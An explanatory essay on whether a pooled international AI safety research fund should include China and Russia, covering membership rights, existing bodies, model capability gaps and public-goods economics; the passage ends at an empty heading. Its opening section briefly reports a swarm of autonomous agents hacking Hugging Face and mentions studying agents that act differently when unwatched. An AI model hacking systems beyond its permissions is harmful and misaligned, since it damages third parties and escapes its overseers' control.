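# Should an international AI safety fund include China and other rival powers?

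## What is a pooled AI safety fund, and what would membership mean?

An international AI safety fund pools money from several states for research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Scientists and governments have proposed such funds in different forms. Any such fund needs a rule on membership, and the hard cases are states that the main contributors regard as rivals, chiefly China but also Russia.

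A pooled fund combines money from several states, and sometimes from companies or foundations, and allocates it through a single decision process. If Britain, Japan and Canada pooled their AI safety grants, a common board would choose the recipients. Japanese money might then go to a Canadian laboratory, and the Japanese government would have accepted this in advance. If the three countries instead ran separate grant programmes and their officials met twice a year to compare notes, they would be coordinating their spending but not pooling it, because each government would still decide alone how to spend its own money.

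### What the money would buy

AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out long chains of actions on their own) belonging to the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Relevant research includes ways to test how agents behave before anyone relies on them, monitor them while they work, and confine them to the machines they have permission to use.

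Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some important safety measures may also make AI systems more capable, and that others may need very capable systems to work at all. Promising to pay only for safety is therefore not enough, and somebody has to judge what else each project might produce.

The same paper gives the usual reason for public money. A company that makes its systems safer bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others who pay nothing, so it will tend to spend less on safety than would be good for everyone. States face a similar temptation, since each can wait for the others to pay. A common fund is one way to get them to contribute together.

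Verification research is a branch of this work that is especially relevant to rivals. It develops methods for one party to check another's claims about its AI systems or computing hardware. For example, a government might declare that none of its data centres is training a model above an agreed size. Other governments would want to check this, and the first government would want them to do so without seeing its models or customers' data. A technique for doing this is of little use if the inspected state does not trust it.

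Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model's standing can change within months. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because American developers had released newer models.

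### Five rights of membership

A hypothetical fund with $500 million to spend each year could make 250 grants averaging $2 million. States would supply most of the money, a board of contributors would set priorities, and expert panels would choose among applications from universities, non-profit institutes and companies. The fund would publish most of the results after checking them for details that could be dangerous if misused.

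China's membership in this fund could include at least five rights, and the fund can grant or withhold each one separately.

A state may have the right to pay in. This matters because a fund can refuse money, and a state whose money it accepts has some claim to be told how the fund spends it. If China supplied a tenth of the imaginary budget, its $50 million would cover 25 average grants.

Voting on what the fund supports is a separate matter. A state with a board seat can steer funding towards the risks that worry it most, or away from work it finds inconvenient. Depending on the rules, it may also read the applications, including unsuccessful ones, and learn where other countries' researchers think the field is going.

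In practice, the right to receive grants belongs to institutions, such as universities and companies, rather than to governments. The fund's rules determine whether an applicant's home country disqualifies it.

Another right, the right to work inside funded projects, concerns individual people. Those who work on a project see the code, failed experiments and half-formed ideas that never reach a published paper. Scientists move between countries, so their citizenship may not match the fund's membership. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019; 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She also puts the Chinese share of the top AI researchers in the United States at 35.7% in 2025. Even a fund with no Chinese institutions would therefore probably pay many people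 born in China, unless it screened them out by origin and did without their work.

The last right is to see results before publication. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish public goods from club goods. Many parties can use either kind at once without using it up, but it is hard to shut anyone out of a public good, while the owners of a club good, such as a satellite network, can exclude outsiders. A safety result in a fund's internal files is a club good. Publication makes it a public good, as available in Beijing or Moscow as in London. Early access to an ordinary paper therefore gives members a head start of a few weeks or months. Access is much more valuable when the fund never publishes the result, as might happen with a reliable method for breaking the safeguards of a widely used model.

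A state can hold some of these rights without the others, so whether it counts as a member depends on how the word is defined. Suppose a university in Shanghai wins $2 million from the imaginary fund to study how AI agents behave when nobody is watching them. The Chinese government has paid nothing, has no vote, and reads the findings when everyone else does, but Chinese scientists hold a grant and work inside a funded project. Alternatively, Beijing could pay its $50 million and vote on priorities while the rules kept Chinese laboratories out of any project that handles unreleased models.

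Proposals can therefore range from a universal fund, open to any state that accepts its rules, including rivals, to an allied fund, which chooses members for their political alignment or existing security ties. Neither label determines who holds each of the five rights. A universal fund might reserve its most sensitive projects for a few members, while an allied fund that publishes everything and takes applications from anywhere would give a rival much of what a universal fund would.

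### Who the rivals are, and how close to the frontier

A rival power is a state that the fund's main contributors treat as a strategic competitor. If Beijing had founded the fund, the United States would be the rival. But the main contributors are likely to be the United States and its allies, which makes China the main rival and Russia the second, though the two are different cases.

China builds models close to the frontier. The Straits Times describes the United States and China as the makers of the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind. The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. How far they trail US developers depends a good deal on the measure used.

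The latest estimate, dated 3 December 2026, puts the lag between open-weight and proprietary models at about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched each one's score on a common index. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days before the estimate. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so any single estimate depends partly on its date.

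Not all open-weight models are Chinese. The best American one on the same date, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Some Chinese models are also closed, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026, names Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model of any kind, so for now Raschka's figure can also be used to measure how far behind China is.

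Most other measures show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks, including two with problems that developers could not have seen in training. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that on cybersecurity tasks alone, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

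A much smaller estimate came from an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who put the gap at only 3% in October 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The comparison uses a single benchmark, on which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Some weeks later, Tom's Hardware listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on a broader index. Such percentages are a poor guide to how far behind a model is in time, because strong models score close together on an easy test and further apart on a hard one.

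A fair working range for the gap is three to eight months. The low end comes from scores of public models and the high end from the US government's tests. Raschka notes that the true gap could be longer, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The high end also calls for caution, because CAISI, which ran the government's tests, belongs to one of the competitors. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* observed that CAISI reported a widening gap, while an independent index showed a roughly constant one. A journalist at Tom's Hardware projects that the gap could reach nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms in Asian data centres, and because American developers now guard better against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

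Even an exact figure for the American lead would not settle how much a shared fund could safely give away. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how big a lead America needs, and no one had a clear answer. People disagree about whether a lead of a few months is comfortable or alarmingly thin.

Russia does not build models near the frontier, though the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on China. It is mostly the absence of Russian models from comparisons of the leading systems, which set American models against Chinese ones. The Straits Times also describes a "two-horse race". One reason to include China in a fund is that Chinese companies make some of the systems that safety research is supposed to make safe. That reason hardly applies to Russia today. A case for Russian membership would have to rest on something else, such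 as Russia's use of models built elsewhere (anyone in Russia can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example), the skills of its scientists, or its part in any later agreement that needs verification.

### Could, should, and on what terms

Whether to admit China or Russia is three separate questions, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Whether a rival could join depends on laws, budgets and the willingness of governments, including the rival's own, which may not want to apply. The answer can change within months. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models, and in the same month the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold further talks on AI safety.

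Whether a rival should join depends on whether its membership would make serious harm from AI less likely, after accounting for any capability or access it might gain. Political support is a separate question, since the best fund might be one that no parliament would approve this year, while governments might all sign one that does nothing for safety.

It is hard to judge whether the fund should include a rival power until we know which of the five rights that country would have. Someone may reasonably favour grants to Chinese universities but oppose giving Beijing early sight of unpublished results, and want neither for Russia. In the imaginary fund, a 25-grant programme open to Chinese universities and a Chinese vote over the whole $500 million would both count as including China, but their risks would be quite different.

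## Which AI safety bodies include China, and who wants that changed?

No intergovernmental fund for AI safety research has both the United States and China as members. China takes part in several bodies that assess AI risks or discuss what to do about them, but those bodies do not fund research. The international programmes that do are small and get much of their budget from companies and charitable foundations.

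| Body | Main activity | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Compares methods of testing models | Member | Not a member | Not a member |
| Alignment Project | Funds research | Companies and a foundation, not the government | Not a partner | Not a partner |
| AI Safety Fund | Funds research | Companies and foundations | Not a donor | Not a donor |
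| International AI Safety Report | Reviews the science | Took part in the first edition | Has a nominee on the advisory panel | Not on the panel |
| Singapore Consensus | Lists research priorities | Individual researchers | Individual researchers | None known |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reviews the science | As a UN member | As a UN member | As a UN member |
| CnAISDA | Represents China abroad | No | Yes | No |
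| World AI Cooperation Organization | Standards, training, joint projects | Not a member | Founder and host | Founding member |

### The institutes and the money

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of AI, often by testing advanced models. Britain and the United States set up the first ones in 2023. A year later they formed an international network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

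China was not part of the international network of AI safety institutes. When *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compared official statements from the two countries, China had not yet announced an institute, so it had no obvious body to represent it. The American institute was promising an "inclusive" network and wanted countries everywhere to adopt its safety practices. China has since created a counterpart, but it remains outside the network.

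In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name when it became CAISI earlier that year. The network has no common grant fund, so if China joined, its scientists would gain regular contact with foreign testers but no vote on research budgets.

The Alignment Project comes closer to a pooled fund. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, British research agencies, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and in February 2026 the British government put the total at £27 million. Neither the US government nor the Chinese government is a partner.

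Researchers outside Britain can apply, and the first grants went to teams in several countries. It is unclear whether a university in China could win a grant, because a British funder must still follow export-control law and its government's guidance on research security. The Project gives researchers in some non-paying countries one of the five rights, the right to receive grants, while its partners keep control of the money.

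The AI Safety Fund has no state money. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the forum's founding companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists contributed a little over $10 million, and an independent organisation, Meridian Prime, administers the fund. The last call for proposals listed there closed in January 2025 and covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents. The forum's description contains no rule on applicants' countries. The whole fund would pay for five of the hypothetical grants in the previous section, at an average of $2 million each.

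### Where China already takes part

The broadest scientific exercise is the International AI Safety Report, which is led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and reviews research on the risks of advanced AI. About 30 countries, including China, have nominated experts to its advisory panel. Rivals can share this work fairly easily because the panel comments on drafts and the report describes the evidence without recommending particular policies.

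The Singapore Consensus went further by proposing what research to do. In April 2025, researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions met in Singapore and agreed on priorities under three headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after deployment. They also looked for topics on which competitors would have a selfish reason to share results. A fund's board would need a similar list. But the participants signed as individuals, and no government promised to pay for the research.

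The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members, who include Chinese experts, serve in a personal capacity. This panel too reviews evidence and does not fund research. The UN has considered a fund to help poorer countries build and use AI, but not to pay for safety research. The Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out ways to finance that help, taking account of an advisory body's earlier proposal for a global AI fund.

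China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* and found that CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Tsinghua University is at its centre, and the association's listed address and telephone number are there. Other members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry.

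As of mid-2025, the association's main job was to represent China in talks with foreigners. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself, although several of its members did. Singer and his co-authors thought the government supported the association mainly to take part in global discussions, while some of its leading experts seemed genuinely worried about catastrophe.

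CnAISDA would be a fund's natural first contact in China, but an awkward partner. Its leaders credibly claim official backing, yet its exact relationship to the government is unclear, so a foreign board could not be sure whether the association's promises bound anyone else. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also does work for the military industry, including testing services. A funder could give money to Tsinghua without involving the centre, but that separation would be harder if the association itself were a member of the fund.

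### The organisation in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's largest initiative in this area. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its governance.

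The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). No member of the G7 or the European Union signed (The Business Times, *Waico*). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, followed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

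By November the total was 38. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first to ratify the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later the same month.

Kenya was a founding member of both the safety institutes' network and WAICO, the Shanghai organisation, according to the list of signatories in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. Other governments could join both, and a state that belonged to both an allied fund and WAICO could carry ideas or documents between them.

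WAICO does not appear to have a research fund. In its accounts of the signing and the ratification, the Chinese foreign ministry mentions no fund or budget and does not say who will pay for the organisation's staff and offices. In November the spokesman was still talking about getting the organisation running, and said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

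Its announced functions include making technical standards more consistent, helping AI products work together and encouraging open-source development, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* also mentions joint scientific and educational projects, which are the closest of its functions to research funding. Those projects could include safety research, and safe AI is among the organisation's stated aims, but nobody has yet announced a grant programme for safety research.

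Russia's reasons for joining had little to do with catastrophic risk. In the Interfax report, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko described Russia as one of the few countries with its own large language models, and hoped membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets. That is an ordinary motive for joining a trade-focused organisation, but it is little evidence of whether Russia would want to pay for safety research or accept inspections.

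### The case for wide membership

Scientists made the most direct proposal for a shared fund. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, held its third session in Venice in September 2024. The participants included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Yao and Xue both later became leading figures in CnAISDA.

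IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called on states, philanthropists, companies and experts to support basic safety research and verification research through "a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds". States would at first use the resulting verification methods to check developers, for example by confirming the results of a company's safety tests. They might later use them to check each other.

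The scientists argued that a broad range of governments and philanthropists should fund the research to keep it independent. They also argued that researchers from different countries should work together to develop the verification methods and try to break them, because states will otherwise have little reason to trust the methods. The second argument is the stronger case for including China. A fund with many donors could be independent without Chinese money, but a method meant to satisfy the Chinese government has to hold up when examined by people that government trusts.

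The consensus statement calls for the funds to grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures". *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an account of the meeting by *Noema* editor Gardels, instead gives the eventual target as a third of AI research and development. That figure may come from an earlier draft. It also matches a demand by participants at the first IDAIS meeting, in 2023, that developers spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

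If the world spent $100 billion a year on AI research and development, a third would be $33 billion. If 5% counted as a significant fraction, the funds would need $5 billion, still 500 times the founding sum of the AI Safety Fund. A few foundations could not cover either amount, so the choice of member states would become a serious budget question.

The Venice statement does not settle that choice. It calls for several funds but does not require each of them to admit everybody. A Chinese fund and a Western one that agreed to test each other's verification methods might satisfy most of it. But the signatories also asked states to treat safety as a cooperative area, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. This is a bigger request than money, because it assumes that the separation is possible.

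Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues make the economic argument in their Oxford-led paper on AI safety as a global public good. A published safety result is a public good, so there is a case for everyone who benefits to help pay for it. This helps identify whom a fund might ask for money, but it does not show that every payer should have a vote or see unpublished results.

Chinese officials apply similar language more broadly. The government's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI itself, not only its safety, as a possible international public good. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for sharing knowledge and making AI technologies available on open-source terms. China invited all parties to join WAICO before it was founded. Xi Jinping warned against applying the idea of national security too broadly to AI when he opened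 a conference in Shanghai the day after the signing.

The Chinese government and the Venice scientists both want wide membership, but of different things. The scientists want a protected area for safety research while competition continues elsewhere. Beijing's larger complaint is about unequal access to the technology, which a fund would not resolve if it shared safety results while its main contributors kept their controls on chips. China's general invitations make an application to a safety fund on the Venice model more plausible, but it has not publicly offered to pay into one.

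UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest case for inclusion at the Shanghai conference: "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). He was talking about governing AI, where rules made without an affected country may lack legitimacy. A research fund depends more on good projects than on legitimacy, so his principle applies to it only in part. His argument is also one of the few here that apply to Russia as much as to China. The Venice meeting was between Chinese and Western scientists, and its case for trusted verification would apply to Russia only if Russia joined an agreement that needed verifying.

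### Allies first, or allies only

Several proposals would begin with a narrower group. Some are called "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states jointly fund. The name refers to sharing costs and facilities, and supporters disagree about who should belong. Some European versions would start with EU states and add trusted partners from outside the EU. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) found proposals with total budgets above $100 billion.

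Such a laboratory would usually build advanced AI as well as study its safety, so its founders would have more reason to choose members carefully than a fund that only made grants for published research. An argument for excluding China from a joint laboratory with its own frontier models does not necessarily apply to a grant programme on testing methods.

A 2024 US Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have told federal officials to seek a coalition of like-minded countries on AI innovation and standards, according to a summary quoted by Wasil and Durgin. Participants would have needed adequate research security, intellectual property protection, and safety standards. A country can improve its research security in a few years, but China could meet every technical condition and still be excluded, because whether a country counts as like-minded is a political judgement.

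Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of putting democracies first. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued for a coalition of democracies that would secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by restricting rivals' access to chips. The coalition would then offer the benefits to a growing circle of countries in return for their support, until eventually even adversaries such as China found it better to accept its terms than to compete.

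His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is about the speed of AI development and proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and then global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. None of the steps is a research fund, so they are weak evidence of whether he would want China in one. Taken together, his essays place him among those who would cooperate with China eventually, after the democracies have strengthened their position.

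Other analysts object to cooperation itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants AI agreements because it intends to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to the rules. They add that China, being behind, gains from anything that slows the leader, and that meaningful verification is almost impossible. They conclude that the United States should restrict its adversaries' access to advanced AI and move as fast as it can.

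They call WAICO a "parallel-institution play" that lets Beijing set the rules, and they call multilateral AI governance in general "an attack vector". They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing both phrases, and that they then edited it. The section's ideas and structure came from a conversation between one of them and Claude. The argument about cheating appears elsewhere in the article.

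They argue against an arms-control treaty, whose members can gain by secretly breaking its limits. A fund that only pays for published research sets no limits to break, so their objection about cheating is weaker against a fund. Their other worry, that cooperation spreads useful technology, applies fully. They would also deny the technology to Russia. Since they trace the problem to the nature of these governments, better behaviour by Chinese AI laboratories would probably not change their minds.

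Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) write in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Chinese diplomats are trying to shape AI norms and standards while these are still unsettled. They argue that the country that sets standards can give its own companies a lasting advantage. This is mainly a reason to worry about bodies that China leads. China would have much less influence over standards in a fund where it held one vote among many, though perhaps still some, because a board that pays for research on testing methods also affects which methods become standard.

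Concern about rival institutions extends beyond the United States. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, warns Europe about China's "parallel-institution" strategy and its promotion of state control over information. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, says the United States and China are both building blocs. The United States relies on its control of chips and other essential technology, while China offers access, training, infrastructure and multilateral institutions. If INSS is right, Beijing would see an allied fund much as critics see WAICO.

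### Where the two sides differ on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give the character of a government. Much of it depends on factual claims, and evidence could in principle move people on these:

- Supporters of wide membership expect Chinese developers to use safety methods more readily if Chinese scientists helped to create them. Supporters of an allied fund can reply that published methods will reach China anyway, or that developers there will ignore them whoever pays.
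- The Venice scientists believe that states can separate safety research from the race for capabilities. Their opponents think that a shared project would pass on useful skills and information along with the safety results.
- One side thinks that a rival with safer AI is less dangerous to everyone. The other fears that the rival will use the same knowledge to deploy powerful systems sooner, or with more confidence.
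- People disagree about whether verification can work between adversaries. The scientists in Venice drew hope from past agreements that rested on trusted verification, while Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson from Germany after the First World War and from the Soviet Union.
- Those who would admit China later assume that a stronger coalition will be able to get better terms. This depends on the democracies keeping their lead, and on China still wanting to join once it has built institutions of its own.
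- There is also a question about what a seat would do to China's conduct. Membership might give Chinese officials and scientists a reason to defend safety work at home, or it might mainly give Beijing a way to steer the fund and collect information.

The first of these claims matters little for Russia while its developers remain far from the frontier. The claims about leakage, verification and conduct inside an organisation matter for both countries, though the answers may differ.

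## What does the economics of public goods say about who should be a member?

Published safety research is a public good, so developers in China can use it whether or not China belongs to the fund that paid for it. This weakens a common argument on each side of the membership debate.

Excluding China saves little, but China could get the results without joining, so access to them is not an argument for including it. Chinese membership would mainly add money and influence, which could run both ways. Beijing would have a say in what the fund studies, and the fund might have a better chance of getting its methods used in China.

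The results of safety research are a public good, but the inputs are not. Blomquist and colleagues note that research money, computing power and specialist staff are scarce and easy to withhold. A grant that goes to Shanghai cannot also go to Toronto. They add that governments may want to keep some safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even when sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. Excluding a rival from the fund would keep such tools from it.

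### Free riding

Free riding means using something while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose $1 million of research brings $3 million in benefits, which several countries share equally. If there are two countries, each gets $1.5 million, so either would gain even if it paid for all the research itself. If there are ten, each gets $300,000, so none would pay for it alone, even though the total benefit is three times the cost.

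Olson (1965) made this problem of group size famous in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from the good to supply it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may sometimes be in that position on AI safety, though they warn that powers acting separately may speed up the race between them.

Olson's argument usually favours small groups. It depends on how many members there are and how much each has at stake, so it applies to rivals as well as allies. A fund with only the United States and China would have fewer members than any likely allied fund, and both would have a great deal at stake because they make the world's most powerful models. Adding 20 small allies would bring in many more governments with a reason to let others pay.

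An allied fund does not stop China from free riding either. If the fund refuses Chinese money, China can use the research without paying for it. The allies might resent the bill, but they should want China to use the research, because a developer that uses a safety method without paying for it is less likely to cause an accident that harms everyone than one that ignores the method.

### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

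Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this with two other cases. In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, just as an island's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch of its sea wall. In a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the level provided is 16 when efforts add up, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

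Hirshleifer showed that underprovision is milder for weakest-link goods, and worse for best-shot goods, than for goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. A sea wall is a weakest-link good, and a landowner who neglects his stretch floods his own house along with everyone else's. With a best-shot good, only the best effort counts, so everyone except the leader can do nothing without losing by it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments where people chose in turn, and the results strongly supported them. Governments may behave differently from people in a laboratory.

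In an early application to AI, AI Impacts (2016) seemed more hopeful about best-shot goods. It argued that somebody will probably provide defence against asteroids, for example, because at least one country is likely to have both the means and a good enough reason to act alone. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's result, since one country may pay for a good and still buy less of it than would be best for the world because it ignores the benefit to others.

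Discovering a safety method resembles a best-shot good. Once one team has found a reliable way to keep AI agents on the machines they are permitted to use, a second team that finds the same thing adds little. If the best laboratories are in allied countries, a fund limited to allies could pay for most of the discoveries that a universal fund would.

The resemblance is imperfect because nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. Suppose each team has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five teams and 74% with six. The sixth team would therefore help whether it was Chinese or Canadian. Verification research is a clearer exception. Both sides have to trust the methods, so even at the research stage their value depends on how far the more doubtful government trusts them.

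Applying a safety method everywhere is closer to a weakest-link good. If an accident at any frontier developer could harm the whole world, careful work in California does not protect anyone from careless work in Hangzhou, or the reverse. Hirshleifer's result gives some reason for optimism, because a careless developer also endangers itself. But that danger only encourages care if the developer believes in it and worries about it more than about falling behind competitors.

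The economic case for including China is therefore stronger for adoption than for discovery. The strength of the adoption case depends on how much membership would change what Chinese developers do, and on what the fund would lose by admitting China.

### A worked example

Suppose two blocs, the allies and a rival, each have a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe over the next decade. Safety research cuts that probability by a fraction *e* wherever developers adopt it. The allies always adopt it, and the rival does so with probability *q*.

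With an allied fund, the allies' risk falls to r(1 − e), and the rival's falls on average to r(1 − qe). For small risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is close to their sum, r[2 − e(1 + q)].

A universal fund might raise the rival's probability of adoption from *q* to *q′*. It might also make the research less effective, lowering *e* to *e′*. The board might avoid subjects that embarrass one of its members, for example, or take longer to agree, or lose the money of a government that refuses to sit beside China. The total risk is then r[2 − e′(1 + q′)], so inclusion reduces risk when

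e′(1 + q′) > e(1 + q).

The table is based on three assumptions: *r* is 2%, research halves the risk where developers adopt it, and membership raises the rival's chance of adoption from 50% to 80%.

| Fund | Allies' risk | Rival's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fund | 2.00% | 2.00% | 4.00% |
| Allied fund | 1.00% | 1.50% | 2.50% |
| Universal fund, equally effective | 1.00% | 1.20% | 2.20% |
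| Universal fund, 10% less effective | 1.10% | 1.28% | 2.38% |
| Universal fund, 20% less effective | 1.20% | 1.36% | 2.56% |

On these numbers, a universal fund is better than an allied one as long as including the rival reduces the fund's effectiveness by less than about 17%. At a loss of 10%, the universal fund is still better overall, but the allies' own systems are slightly more dangerous than they would be with an allied fund, and all the improvement is in the rival's laboratories. A government would find that hard to explain to its voters, even though a catastrophe in either place would harm them.

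Including a rival is worthwhile if the fund loses no more than (q′ − q)/(1 + q′) of its effectiveness, where q and q′ are the rival's chances of adopting the research without and with membership. This limit depends heavily on how much membership changes adoption. If membership raised the chance of adoption from 80% to 90%, the limit would be only about 5%. If it raised the chance from 10% to 60%, the limit would be 31%. Even if the rival went from never adopting to always adopting, the limit would be 50%. Chinese money and talent might also improve the research, which would make inclusion worthwhile even if adoption did not change.

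The example assumes that both blocs start with the same risk. If the rival's initial risk were twice the allies', the acceptable loss would rise from 17% to 23%, and if it were half the allies', the acceptable loss would fall to 11%. Russia does not build models near the frontier, so it comes close to the extreme case where the rival's risk is zero and adoption there makes no difference to the total. In that case, admitting Russia would help only if its money or scientists improved the fund's research. This could change if Russian organisations began to deploy powerful foreign models in dangerous ways.

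Leakage makes the test harder to pass. Let *L* be the extra probability of catastrophe, or an equivalent harm, that comes from useful capabilities or sensitive information reaching the rival through the fund. Inclusion then pays only if

r[e′(1 + q′) − e(1 + q)] > L.

If the loss is 10%, as in the table, the left side is 0.12 percentage points, so the allied fund is better if the harm from leakage is greater than that. The left side grows with *r*, so someone who puts each bloc's risk at 5% could accept up to 0.3 points of harm from leakage, while someone who puts it at 0.1% could accept only 0.006. People who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely therefore have good reason to refuse even a small leak, and two people who agree about what China would do may still disagree about membership because they estimate *r* differently.

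No one has a reliable figure for any of these inputs. Without leakage, the answer depends only on *q*, *q′* and the proportion of effectiveness lost, not on how dangerous AI is or how well safety research works. With leakage, both of those matter too. Chinese developers' current use of published methods gives some evidence about *q*, but *q′* is harder to estimate because no comparable fund has admitted China. *L* depends on the project, and may be close to zero for some work that the fund publishes in full. The calculation also assumes that only research changes *r*, but in some models of AI races a developer with safer technology takes more risks.

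### Clubs and the cost of another member

James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs gives an economic reason to limit membership in groups that share a club good, such as a private swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should stop growing when the added crowding would outweigh the savings.

A fund might own something similar, such as a secure laboratory. If five states shared one that cost $100 million, each would pay $20 million. A sixth member would lower each share to about $16.7 million, saving the other five $3.3 million each. They should refuse it if longer queues or weaker secrecy would harm each of them by more than that. Published research never becomes crowded, so Buchanan's theory gives no reason to limit who uses it. A larger board might still be slower to make decisions.

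Marciano (2021), in *Retrospectives*, explains that Buchanan also wanted each member to pay exactly what it was willing to pay. China, for example, might pay only towards verification research. But this is harder to arrange for a public good, because a state that will get the results anyway has a reason to understate what they are worth to it.

Club theory also fits a safety fund badly because outsiders can harm the members. When a swimming club turns someone away, its members are no worse off. But a country outside a safety fund may still build an AI system that harms the fund's members, so in deciding whether to keep the fund small, they have to weigh how exclusion would affect that country's behaviour.

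### Starting with the committed

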